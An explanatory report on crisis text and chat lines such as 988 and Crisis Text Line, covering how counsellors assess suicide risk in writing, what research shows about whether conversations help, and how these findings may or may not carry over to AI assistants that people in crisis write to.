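# Crisis text lines and AI assistants: helping people in suicidal crisis through words alone

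## What is a crisis text service, and what can its counsellors not do?

A crisis text service answers people in acute distress by text message or online chat, usually for free and at any hour. It grew out of the telephone crisis line, which is more than sixty years old, and works in much the same way. A person in distress makes contact, a trained volunteer or staff member replies, and they talk through the problem in a single conversation. "Crisis service" covers phone, text and chat lines, and a "texter" is anyone who writes to one, from a phone or a web page.

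People text crisis services about panic, bullying, break-ups and loneliness, and most of them never mention suicide. When someone does, the counsellor has to judge how much danger that person is in and help them stay safe, mostly in writing and often without knowing who or where they are.

### The services behind the research

Five services recur in the studies. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the US national line, a network of more than 200 independent centres that take calls, texts and chats. In July 2022 it replaced the ten-digit National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, whose chat network was studied in some of the older research. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, the network generally offers a text first to counsellors in the state matching the phone's area code. If none of them picks it up within five minutes, it goes to a national backup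 pool.

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that began in 2013, works only in writing, with volunteers who answer remotely. According to its *United in Empathy 2022* (2023), texters started 1.3 million conversations in 2022. The Dutch service 113, named after its phone number, offers suicide prevention by phone and chat. The Danish helpline BørneTelefonen serves children and teenagers.

Unlike the other services, Koko has no counsellors. It is an automated platform where users write short supportive messages to one another, and its software points people who seem to be in crisis towards help. This makes it more similar to an AI assistant (a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) than any staffed line is.

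### One conversation from start to finish

The conversation below is invented, as are both people in it. Its steps follow the procedures that Crisis Text Line has published.

Dana, a nineteen-year-old student, texts HOME to 741741 at one in the morning. In two automated messages, the service tells her that a volunteer will join her and invites her to briefly describe what is wrong. She answers that she has failed her exams and cannot see the point of anything. While she waits, a machine-learning model ranks the queue by likely danger, so texters who seem at high risk of suicide go ahead of people who arrived earlier with milder problems. Crisis Text Line (2020) reported an average wait of 25 seconds for high-risk texters. Others usually wait less than five minutes, but longer on busy nights.

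Sam, the volunteer who answers, has had thirty hours of online training, five of them on suicide. A paid supervisor can follow the conversation live. Sam introduces himself, asks what happened, and restates Dana's answers in his own words to check that he has understood. He learns that her parents do not know about the exams and that her flatmate is away.

The exchange so far has followed a common pattern. Medical Xpress (2016) reported on researchers who analysed a large body of text counselling and found five stages in every conversation: introduction, problem setting, problem exploration, problem solving and wrap-up. Vera House's *Web Chat Training Tool* teaches volunteers much the same order, with the middle of the conversation focused on naming a goal and finding next steps towards it.

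Sam asks Dana directly whether she has thought about ending her life. She says yes, most nights this week, so he asks a fixed set of questions about whether she has a plan, whether she has the means to carry it out, and whether she intends to act within the next day or two. These questions, and any about past attempts, make up the risk assessment. Dana has no plan. If she had said yes to every question, Sam and his supervisor would have treated her as at imminent risk, meaning she might attempt suicide within hours unless something changed.

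They then discuss the rest of the night. Dana says that music helps a little and that her older sister usually stays up late. She agrees to message her sister now and to go to the student counselling office in the morning. With more time, Sam could help her write a full safety plan listing her warning signs, what she can do when they appear, whom she can contact, and how to make her surroundings safer.

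He also sends her a link to a national organisation that can direct her to support nearby. He cannot recommend a particular clinic because he does not know what city she is in, which is the explanation that a Crisis Text Line representative gave in Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021). Giving someone a link, a number or a name and leaving the rest to them is a cold referral. In a warm referral the helper makes the contact with the person or for them. One research team that interviewed young adults about suicidal thoughts planned for exactly this: if a participant turned out to be in serious danger, the interviewer would stop and set up a three-way call with 988, or stay on the video link while the participant rang. (Nobody needed it.)

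Before closing, Sam asks Dana how she feels compared with an hour ago. Conversations usually last between 15 and 45 minutes, according to Crisis Text Line's *Reach a Volunteer Crisis Counselor*, and this one has lasted 40. Dana then receives an optional survey. She may or may not open the referral link. The share of referred people who go on to use a service is called referral uptake. Researchers measure it from the receiving service's records, by asking people afterwards, or by counting clicks, though someone who clicks may not go on to keep an appointment.

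If Dana had texted 988, she would have had more steps to complete before reaching a person. The 988 Lifeline describes a menu of services, terms to accept by texting "next", a short survey, and then a waiting message with further optional questions. Its counsellors also ask about safety right after saying hello, whereas Sam let Dana explain herself first. The wait is also less predictable. GAO found that the monthly average wait for texts ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes between July 2022 and September 2025.

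### Who writes in, and why they prefer writing

Texts and chats make up about a third of contacts with 988. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 23.3 million contacts between the launch and March 2026, including 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats (*988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, 2026). Since late 2025, the monthly total for calls, texts and chats has often approached or exceeded 700,000. Texting has grown fastest. According to GAO, it rose from 33,279 texts in July 2022 to 119,747 in September 2025, overtaking chat during that period.

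*Individuals who text crisis text line* (Pisani, Gould and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest description of texters. It covers 85,877 people who contacted Crisis Text Line in the year from October 2017 and answered at least the first survey question. Three-quarters were under 25, and one in ten was 13 or younger. Of those who stated a gender, 79% were female. Nearly half described themselves as something other than heterosexual. About 80% scored above the usual clinical cutoff on short screening questions for depression, and about the same share did for anxiety.

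Counsellors recorded suicidal thoughts in 23% of these texters. For most of them, it went no further than thoughts or a plan. Another 5% had a plan and the means to carry it out, and a further 1.4%, or 1,213 people, also intended to act within 24 hours. Fewer than a quarter of this last group said they turned to a doctor or therapist in a crisis, about the same as in the whole sample (23%), and 29% had asked for help nowhere else, compared with 28% overall.

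The sample is incomplete, though. Only 22.5% of texters answered the survey, and Crisis Text Line does not send one after a conversation that ended with emergency services. The study also left out exchanges of ten messages or fewer. Pisani and colleagues weighted the answers to account for the missing people, and the estimates barely changed, but weighting can only correct for recorded differences. In a later review of its first ten years, Crisis Text Line put the share of conversations with imminent risk at 3%, about twice the share in the survey sample. Different years and definitions may explain some of that gap, and the missing people probably explain some of it too.

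Men are also underrepresented among texters. They account for the vast majority of suicide deaths in the United States but only 14% of the texters who gave a gender. *Young males in crisis* reports a similar imbalance at another service, which offers young people counselling by messenger: 20% of the 9,582 users analysed were male. Findings about text counselling therefore mostly concern girls and young women, and applying them to middle-aged men involves some guesswork.

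Among Crisis Text Line's texters, 47% said they were more comfortable texting than talking about private matters, and 34% said they were too embarrassed to talk to someone. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (Foster, 2026) gives more detailed reasons for texting rather than calling, drawn from interviews with 39 young adults in Oregon who had at some time had suicidal thoughts. Texting is silent, so parents in the next room hear nothing. One participant had used it in abusive homes where speaking aloud could have been dangerous, and others had texted from a bus and from the middle of a lecture. Participants liked being able to think and edit before sending. They also liked being anonymous, and several feared that a frank answer would bring the police or a hospital stay. Some wrote to a stranger because they did not want to wear out their friends.

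Not all participants shared this preference. A few found a human voice warmer, and many complained of counsellors who seemed to follow a script. The participants were a small group of volunteers from one state, 26 of whom had used a text service, so their answers are better evidence of what the reasons are than of how common each one is.

### What the counsellor lacks, and what is left

Many of the features that draw people to texting also deprive the counsellor of information. Sam cannot hear Dana's voice, or see whether she is crying or drunk, or what is in the room with her. One of Foster's participants valued texting because a pause on the phone makes the listener think something is wrong, while a pause between messages passes without remark. The counsellor therefore loses the information a pause would have given. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with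 Suicide Risk* points out that telephone counsellors already depend heavily on callers to say outright that they are suicidal. Text counsellors have even fewer other signs to rely on. Schwab-Reese, who studied text and chat transcripts from a US child abuse hotline, adds that it may be harder in writing to build a relationship and a sense that someone is really there.

Sam also doesn't know Dana's address, or her name unless she gives it. After she stops replying, he will probably never find out what happened to her. The services themselves know little more. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) notes that call centres have little data on the support people went on to receive or how they fared.

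Counsellors have some resources besides words. A volunteer who is out of his depth can turn to an experienced supervisor. If a texter at imminent risk cannot or will not agree on a way to stay safe, a Crisis Text Line supervisor can give the texter's phone number and carrier to a local 911 centre, which tries to get help to the person. Sending emergency services to someone, with or without their consent, is called an active rescue. It happens in fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line's conversations, and the volunteer keeps texting while it is under way. On 988's chat line, a counsellor who thinks a person is in danger may ask for more contact details. 988 centres also have follow-up requirements, so there is occasionally a second conversation.

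988 has only a rough idea of where people are. A texter's area code shows where the phone number was issued, which may not be where they live now, and for chats 988 relies on a zip code that the person types in. The network plans to start routing texts by approximate location by April 2027. Until then, many texters will continue to reach counsellors far away. National backup centres answered about 58% of 988's texts between July 2022 and September 2025, although the local share had climbed to 43% by the end of that period. A distant counsellor can listen as well as a local one but is less likely to know which clinic or mobile crisis team covers the texter's town.

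### Why the comparison with AI assistants arises

People in suicidal crisis now also write to chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure alongside the company's estimate of 800 million weekly users. Together, the two estimates give about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week.

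988 handles roughly 700,000 contacts of every kind in a month, but this number is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure counts people worldwide and depends on the company's own way of detecting intent, which can miss people who only hint and include people who do not mean it. The 988 figure counts contacts in one country, most of which may have nothing to do with suicide. Even allowing generously for these differences, an AI company probably encounters more suicidal people in writing than any crisis service does.

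Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI assistant in a mental health crisis, and found that they did so because they could not get to a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. Foster's texters also gave fear of burdening others as a reason for writing to a crisis line. Some people tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who had a therapist, parents and a best friend, but confided her suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot before her death.

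An AI assistant talking with someone in suicidal crisis has most of the counsellor's limitations. It too works from what the person chooses to type, and it can help mainly through words. Its usual response to a suicidal message is a cold referral, in which it gives a hotline number but doesn't connect the person. Unlike Sam, it has no queue and no shift to end. Crisis services have years of research on this kind of work, including evidence that text-based crisis conversations tend to reduce distress, but the findings may not all apply to chatbots.

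A result from a crisis text service applies to an AI assistant only if the assistant has whatever produced the result. If rewording a referral message gets more people to tap the link, an assistant can use the same words, and the result has a fair chance of holding. If an active rescue succeeds because a supervisor passed a phone number to a 911 centre, an assistant with no supervisor and no number cannot do the same. Some results are harder to judge because nobody has isolated the cause. A texter may feel calmer because of what the counsellor wrote or because another human being stayed up to write it, and comparing people before and after a conversation doesn't show which. Whether such a result applies to an assistant is unknown until someone tests it on one directly.

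## Does a text conversation help, and what in it helps?

Most texters who fill in a survey after a crisis conversation say it helped, and nearly half of the suicidal ones say they feel less suicidal. Several services have had similar results, and people who phone give even better reports. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the conversation, because almost no study has compared people who had one with similar people who did not.

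### What people report afterwards

Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, analysed the same 85,877 surveys that Pisani's team used to describe Crisis Text Line's texters. Texters could say whether the conversation had been helpful and whether they now felt more, less or equally hopeful, depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal. Among texters whose counsellor had recorded suicidal thoughts, 46% felt less suicidal, 25% felt the same, 5% felt more suicidal and 24% skipped the question. Of those who answered, 60% felt less suicidal.

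Half of the suicidal texters who scored above the cutoff for depression felt less suicidal afterwards, compared with 64% of those who scored below it. Texters aged 25 or older reported less benefit than younger ones on every question. Children aged 13 and under were more likely than 14-to-24-year-olds to call the conversation helpful, but the suicidal children among them were also more likely to feel more suicidal afterwards.

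The same team had already evaluated the chat network of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the forerunner of 988. That study was better designed in one respect, because chatters rated their distress before and after the chat, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's sense of having changed. Distress fell substantially. Fewer chatters than texters found the conversation helpful, but Gould and colleagues point out that almost 84% of the chatters had current or recent suicidal thoughts, compared with 23% of the texters.

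*Texting for help*, a much smaller Danish study by Sindahl, Cote and colleagues, followed up with children two weeks after they texted BørneTelefonen. Of 6,060 text sessions, 444 involved a child talking about suicide, and 102 of those ended with the child rating how they felt. About a third felt better straight away, and over half left with a plan of action. At the two-week follow-up, more of the suicidal children felt worse than felt better. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether texting did them no lasting good or kept them from feeling even worse. Sindahl and colleagues concluded that texting can help but should be a first step towards more lasting support.

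The closest equivalent for phone calls is *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had phoned one of twelve US centres in 2020 or 2021, on average 13 days after the call. Almost all said the call had helped, and 88% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves, but 41% had had suicidal thoughts again since.

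| Service | Who answered | Result at the end, or as remembered | Result later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | 85,877 of 380,850 texters (22.5%) | 86.5% found it helpful; 46% of suicidal texters felt less suicidal | No follow-up |
| Lifeline chat | 13,130 of 39,911 chatters (33%) | 67% found it helpful; 45% of suicidal chatters felt less suicidal | No follow-up |
| BørneTelefonen | 102 of 444 sessions about suicide (23%) | 36% felt better | After two weeks, 24% felt better and 37% felt worse |
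| Lifeline phone | 77% of callers asked agreed to contact; about 70% of the eligible callers selected took part | 98% said it helped | After 13 days on average, 41% had had suicidal thoughts again |

The phone results look far better than the text results, but they don't show that phoning works better, because the two groups were surveyed differently. The callers were all adults, and each received $50 and was questioned by a trained interviewer over the phone. The texters and chatters got an automated form. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* summarises a study of 526 chats at the Dutch service 113, which found outcomes comparable with those of telephone hotlines.

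### Why these figures are probably too high

More than three-quarters of Crisis Text Line's texters did not answer the survey. Among those who did, 86.5% found the conversation helpful. The share among all texters would be 20% if none of the nonrespondents found it helpful, and 97% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share can't be determined from the survey alone.

The share of users who feel better after a text conversation is probably lower than the published figure, because people who leave annoyed have little reason to fill in a questionnaire and those still in distress may not have the energy. Quebec's digital suicide prevention platform offers a rough check, because its counsellors also recorded their own impressions of each conversation. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, 83% of the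 259 suicidal users who answered a survey said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. The counsellors thought the user felt better in 56% of 4,573 conversations and were unsure about another 34%. Some of the gap must come from that uncertainty, since counsellors often can't tell how someone feels without seeing them. The rest may well come from which users chose to answer the survey.

The studies also leave out some of the people who fared worst. The texters' surveys don't cover active rescues, and neither do the phone interviews, because the Lifeline's counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to be interviewed.

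Even if everyone answered the survey, a before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the improvement to the conversation, including any that would have happened anyway. People contact a crisis service when they feel unusually bad, and such feelings tend to ease with time whatever anyone does. Dana, who texted at one in the morning, might have felt somewhat calmer by twenty to two if she had watched television instead. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

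Contacting a text line may also help in itself, largely apart from what the counsellor replies. Wyn (a pseudonym), a young adult in Oregon whom Kate LaForge interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, said the text lines gave no real help, but that recognising the need for help and asking for it "usually centers me a little".

To say whether a call stopped them from killing themselves, callers must guess what they would have done if nobody had picked up. Their guesses deserve some weight, because they know things about their own intentions that no researcher can observe. But although 88% of callers believe the call held them back, the number of attempts prevented could be much lower. Roughly a quarter of these callers had rated themselves "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts at the time.

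Some researchers have avoided relying on surveys by rating the conversations themselves. In a study of the US Veterans Crisis Line, independent coders rated the first and last parts of 647 calls and found that distress and suicidal urgency fell between them. The Dutch team that compared chats with telephone calls also worked from chat logs, so its results did not depend on who filled in a form afterwards. These ratings show that people are calmer at the end of a typical conversation, but they cannot show how much of the change is due to the counsellor and how much to the passing of time.

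Writing to other people does not always bring relief either. The 113 service also ran a moderated forum where suicidal people wrote to one another. Of the 106 users who answered a survey, 35% felt better after a visit, 53% noticed no change and 12% felt worse. About a fifth found other people's posts distressing. The comparison with counselling is loose because forum users may differ from people who choose a counsellor, but it suggests that having a trained person reply to one individual adds some benefit.

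### Texters who leave early

Some people value text conversations because they are easy to leave. Taylor, another of LaForge's participants, liked being able to send "stop" at any point without the guilt of hanging up on someone.

The service usually doesn't learn why a texter stopped replying. If Dana stops answering after ten minutes, she may have fallen asleep, her flatmate may have come home, or she may have decided that Sam was no use. She may also be in more danger than before. Sam can't tell which from the screen. Researchers have the same difficulty, because the Crisis Text Line surveys leave out very short conversations, and with them the people who gave up near the start.

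On the Quebec platform, a triage form that asked for personal information drove many people away before the conversation had properly begun. Any service that puts questions, menus or consent screens in front of a person in crisis risks the same result. Slow replies may also drive people away. Jazz, who also took part in LaForge's interviews, described bad experiences in which the counsellor took a long time to reply and then sent something that seemed copied and pasted.

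Because a texter may leave mid-conversation, counsellors have a reason to ask about safety early, as 988's do. But several of LaForge's participants disliked feeling hurried from their story to a list of resources, and a person who feels processed may leave sooner. No study has yet shown whether fewer people leave when counsellors ask about safety first or hear the story first.

### Deaths among young people since 988 began

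Surveys can show whether people feel better, but a suicide hotline is meant to prevent deaths. Vishal Patel and two colleagues tried to measure whether 988 had done so in a research letter published in JAMA in April 2026. They used US death records from January 1999 to June 2022 to model the trend in suicides among people aged 15 to 34. They then extended that trend to December 2024 to estimate how many suicides there would have been without 988, and compared the estimate with the actual count.

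*988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports 35,529 suicides, 4,372 (11%) fewer than the 39,901 projected.

A projection of this kind shows that deaths fell below the old trend, but not why. The gap would also include the effects of anything else that changed after the middle of 2022. The country was coming out of a pandemic, and the overall suicide rate was falling too. The projection also assumes that the old trend would have continued. If the rise in young people's suicides was about to level off anyway, the model would have predicted too many deaths, and the difference would have been wrongly attributed to 988.

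Patel's team checked for this in several ways, as *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) describes. They saw no similar change in England, which had no comparable new line. In the ten states where answered calls grew most, suicides among young people were 18.2% below projection, compared with 10.6% in the ten with the lowest uptake, according to *Since the 988 suicide and crisis lifeline rollout in 2022*. Among people aged 65 and over, who are less likely to use the line, suicides were 4.5% below projection.

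The comparison between states is the best evidence in the letter that 988 made a difference, but it also suggests that 988 does not account for the whole 11%. If additional calls explained the entire gap, the states with the lowest uptake should have stayed close to the projection, but they fell below it by almost as much as the country as a whole. The difference between the two groups of states, about eight percentage points, might be a fairer starting point for estimating the effect of heavier use. Even that could overstate the effect, since states that answered many more calls may also have put more money into mobile crisis teams and clinics.

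Patel told Shastri that the findings suggest the federal investment "has translated into measurable reductions" in deaths. That is a reasonable reading of the checks taken together, though a cautious reader would want other teams to reproduce it. The letter offers very little evidence about text conversations in particular, because it measured a national programme of calls, texts and chats together and compared states using answered calls.

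### What the better conversations have in common

Gould's team asked Crisis Text Line's texters whether they felt that the counsellor was genuinely concerned for their well-being. Of those who strongly agreed, 98% found the conversation helpful, compared with 15% of those who strongly disagreed. No other factor in the analysis, including the texter's age, depression and level of suicide risk, was nearly as strongly associated with how helpful texters found the conversation.

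This evidence is weaker than it looks because each texter answered both questions in the same short survey, and a person who has just begun to feel better will tend to think well of whoever was there. The interviews with phone callers partly share this problem. Callers who rated their counsellor higher on connection, joint problem-solving and attention to safety were less likely to report that suicidal thoughts had returned, but they gave those ratings days or weeks after the call, when they already knew how they had been since.

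It is useful to have independent observers judge the counsellor. For *Which Helper Behaviors and Intervention Styles Are Related to Better Short-Term Outcomes*, Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007) had researchers listen silently to 2,611 calls at 14 US centres and record what the helper did and how the caller changed. In the 1,431 crisis calls they analysed, empathy, respect, a supportive manner and collaborative problem-solving were all associated with better outcomes. Active listening, such as restating what the caller has said, was not. So repeating Dana's words back to her is probably not enough unless the helper builds on them.

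Suppose Dana writes that her parents paid for everything and she has wasted it. Sam could answer, "It sounds like you feel you've wasted your parents' money." That is accurate but does little to help her. A better reply is "You've been hiding this from them for two weeks, and that must be exhausting. What are you most afraid they'll say?" This shows that Sam has understood her situation, and it gives her something specific to talk about next.

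Collaborative problem-solving means working out a next step with the person instead of giving them one. Ray, one of the young adults in LaForge's study, asked a counsellor to leave out breathing exercises because they did not help, but the counsellor sent them anyway. Sam asks Dana what has got her through other bad nights. When she mentions music and her sister, he asks which of them she could turn to in the next ten minutes.

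#### Evidence from training counsellors

All of these findings are correlations. Good counselling may improve outcomes, but it is also easier to be warm towards a caller who is already responding. The best way to separate these effects is to change how some counsellors work and see whether their callers do better.

The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could not train every centre at once when it introduced Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day workshop, so it assigned centres at random to earlier or later training. Researchers monitored 1,507 calls and compared counsellors who had taken the course with those who had not. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reports that callers who reached a trained counsellor ended the call less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. The original paper, Gould, Cross and colleagues'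 *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2013), linked the better outcomes to a few habits, including exploring the caller's reasons for living and the friends or relatives they could turn to.

This is the strongest evidence that what a counsellor does during the conversation matters, because chance decided which centres trained first. Sam might use this habit with Dana when she writes that she has thought about ending her life most nights this week. He asks what has stopped her so far. "My sister," she answers. "She'd never get over it." Sam asks what her sister is like, without using the answer to make Dana feel guilty. A few messages later, it seems natural to ask whether her sister might still be awake.

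A later attempt to improve text counselling through training did not have the same success. In the Dutch trial *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, some of 113's counsellors learned motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. If Dana wrote that part of her did not want to die, the counsellor would ask to hear more about that part. Visitors in both groups improved, with no significant difference between the groups. The trial did not assign people at random, and the training was short. Transcripts showed that counsellors were using the techniques, but only 48% of what visitors said about change favoured it, below the 78% benchmark for good practice. The method may not suit a single crisis chat, or the counsellors may not have learned it well enough for the trial to test it fairly.

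Whether the helper is a professional seems to matter little. In a study of 1,206 monitored calls to Canadian centres, callers who reached volunteers did about as well as those who reached paid staff.

#### Evidence from transcripts

Text services keep a complete written record, so researchers can study conversations in large numbers. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) compared more and less successful counsellors across roughly 80,000 text conversations. They measured success by texters' answers to a survey afterwards. The more successful counsellors avoided stock phrases, wrote more when the texter's situation was unclear, and got through the early stages faster, which left more time to work on the problem.

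When Dana texts "I just want it to stop," she might mean her worry about her exams, or she might mean her life. A hurried counsellor would pick one meaning and move on, but Sam, her counsellor, writes back with both possible meanings and asks which is closer.

LaForge and colleagues suggest that the result about speed can be reconciled with the young adults' complaints of being rushed towards resources. Skilled counsellors may build trust quickly because their replies fit what the person has just said, so the conversation can move on without the texter feeling pushed. A counsellor who moves on just as quickly after a generic reply would not have built that trust.

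In *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) devised a way to measure this balance. They reasoned that a message which allows only a narrow range of replies, such as "Who could you call tonight?", is probably moving the conversation forwards. A message that could only have followed a narrow range of statements, such as a comment on Dana hiding her results, is responding to what the person has already said. A message such as "I'm here for you" does neither, since it could follow almost any statement and lead to almost any reply. The scores for counsellors' messages gave some indication of how far a conversation had progressed and how effective it was.

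In *The Most Effective Interventions During Online Suicide Prevention Chats*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on chats between 113's counsellors and 6,903 people who had rated their hopelessness, will to live and similar feelings before and after. They then looked for the counsellor messages that most affected the model's predictions. Positive affirmations and signs of personal involvement made it more likely to predict improvement, while prewritten messages, which counsellors can insert with a keystroke, made it less likely. So when Dana says she nearly did not write, "I'm really glad you did, especially after keeping this to yourself for so long" would probably help her more than the service's standard line about courage.

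In their Danish study, Sindahl and colleagues found that talking about emotions, showing empathy and encouraging the child to talk to someone were associated with better outcomes, while setting boundaries was associated with worse ones. A counsellor might set a boundary by telling a child that the session has to end in five minutes. Cause and effect are especially hard to separate for this finding, because counsellors tend to set boundaries in conversations that are already going badly.

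The same caution applies to most of the transcript research. Stock phrases may put people off, or counsellors may use them more when a person says little. But transcripts, silent monitoring and interviews have different weaknesses, and all support making replies specific to the person and involving them in choosing the next step.

About half of the phone callers in the 2025 study received a referral for mental health services, but Gould and colleagues found no detectable benefit in whether suicidal thoughts returned, whether the call kept callers from killing themselves, or how much it helped. Referrals are meant to help over months, so a study that looked about two weeks ahead could easily miss their value. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of the conversation itself comes from something other than the referral. Callers who made a plan for a future crisis did rate their calls better,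 with 73% saying that the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57% of callers without a plan.

### Does it matter that a person wrote the reply?

Nearly everything associated with a good text conversation is in the text itself. An AI assistant can write a specific reply, a question about what has kept someone going and a plan for the next ten minutes. It can also answer immediately and at length, while a volunteer handling two conversations on a busy night may struggle to do either. In these respects, the findings have a fair chance of applying to AI assistants, though whether assistants actually write this way in a crisis is a separate question.

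In a conversation with an AI assistant, the texter may not believe that somebody cares. The survey question that best predicted a helpful conversation was about genuine concern, so texters were judging the counsellor's mind as well as their words. Human counsellors can also fail to convey concern. Phoebe, in LaForge's study, criticised her experience by comparing it to the automated customer service chatbot on a company website.

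Experiments can test this directly by keeping the words the same and changing who readers believe wrote them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did so in nine studies with 6,282 participants, who received AI-written responses labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants found the responses more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, and the label mattered most for responses that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also felt less supported. An earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) reached the conclusion given in its title, *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*.

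Other results favour AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans*, asked 556 people to judge written responses to descriptions of personal experiences. The judges rated AI responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. But they were reading about someone else's troubles, and recognising that a message is well put is different from being comforted by it. The studies by Rubin and Yin come closer to testing comfort, because participants received replies about their own experiences.

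Together, the experiments suggest that people lose some of the comfort of a message when they know an AI wrote it, but keep much of it. They do not show how large this loss is for someone like Dana, because none of them recruited people in suicidal crisis or measured anything like suicidal intent. The loss could be greater for someone who feels that nobody would care if they died, because a reply from software does little to contradict that, or smaller for someone who turned to an assistant to avoid burdening another person. An assistant should not try to recover the missing comfort by letting the person think that a human is there. It is safer to use the parts of good counselling that do not depend on who is writing, and to help the person reach someone who can be with them that night, as Sam did when he asked about Dana's sister.

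## How do counsellors judge danger from text, and how well?

When Dana told Sam that she had thought about ending her life most nights that week, he had to decide how much danger she was in. Crisis services train counsellors to judge this by asking a few direct questions. The answers show how a person is that night, as far as the person is willing to say. They are much less useful for predicting who will attempt suicide in the months ahead, and machine-learning models trained on medical records predict this no better than the old paper questionnaires.

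### The questions

The US Lifeline adopted standards for assessing suicide risk at all its centres in 2007. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) sets out four things for a counsellor to explore. Suicidal desire is the wish to die, along with feelings that contribute to it, such as hopelessness, feeling trapped, or believing that one is a burden. Capability is whatever makes a person more able to act, including a past attempt, access to means, drunkenness, lack of sleep and severe agitation. Intent means a plan, preparations, a stated intention to die, or an attempt already under way. Buffers are whatever holds the person back, such as having someone else in the house, plans for the future, a sense of duty to family, or a good connection with the counsellor.

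The counsellor then weighs the four together:

| What the person has | If buffers are strong | If buffers are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Desire only | Low risk | Low risk |
| Capability or intent (or both), without desire | Moderate risk | More serious, needs active help |
| Desire with either capability or intent | Moderate risk | Nearly as high as with all three |
| Desire, capability and intent | High risk | High risk |

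Desire alone is a weak sign of danger because so many callers have it, as do many people with depression who never attempt suicide. Joiner and colleagues cite earlier research in which capability was more closely linked than desire to recent attempts and to eventual death by suicide. A committee of researchers and crisis-centre directors built the framework from such studies and from forms that centres already used. Joiner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested it as a whole. The table therefore records expert judgement rather than measured risks.

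Crisis Text Line uses a shorter sequence. In the conversations that Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Text Psychometrics*, its counsellors asked about suicidal thoughts, then a plan, then access to means, then whether the person meant to act within 48 hours. According to Crisis Text Line, about 20% of conversations involve at least some suicidal thoughts and 3% reach imminent risk, which is about one in seven of those involving suicidal thoughts.

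The two schemes can give different ratings for the same person. Dana has suicidal thoughts but no plan, so she gets no further than the second of Crisis Text Line's steps, and she is also at low risk under the Lifeline's framework. If she had attempted suicide at sixteen and had been drinking that evening, she would still have no plan, but she would have both desire and capability, and her Lifeline rating would depend on her buffers. Her flatmate is away and her sister may be asleep. A counsellor who only went through the four steps could miss these factors.

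### How often counsellors ask, and whether asking does harm

The Lifeline wrote its standards partly because counsellors often did not ask callers about suicide. Mishara's team monitored 1,431 crisis calls, and helpers did not ask about suicide in 723 of them. Joiner and colleagues report that helpers did not ask about means in 46% of the 474 calls where suicidal thoughts came up. In 159 calls, helpers knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method, but they asked only 30 of those callers whether an attempt was already under way.

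A companion study followed up 801 callers whom centres had classed as distressed but not suicidal. Of these, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they first rang, and 27 of the 52 said they had told the counsellor. They were recalling the call three weeks later and may have misremembered, but if they were right, about half of the missed callers had told a counsellor who did not follow it up.

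Asking young people about suicide made them no more distressed or suicidal in a randomised trial of suicide screening that Madelyn Gould and colleagues published in 2005. This was also true of those already at risk because of depression, substance use or a past attempt. The trial is the best evidence in Joiner's review against the worry that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head. It did not involve crisis texters, but someone who has just written to a crisis line is more likely to expect the question than a teenager filling in a screening form, so there is little reason to think that asking would do texters more harm.

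The 988 Lifeline now gives counsellors less discretion. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which replaced the 2007 standards, requires them to ask about suicide in every conversation. The Lifeline's accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, tells counsellors to ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can choose their own wording, but in chats and texts they should ask within roughly the first five to seven messages.

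If Dana says yes to the first question, Sam would have to do a full assessment based on the same four parts as in 2007. The second question is meant to establish whether he can safely continue the conversation at all. The opening questions in the earlier standards also covered past attempts, but the new pair focuses on the present and leaves past attempts for the full assessment.

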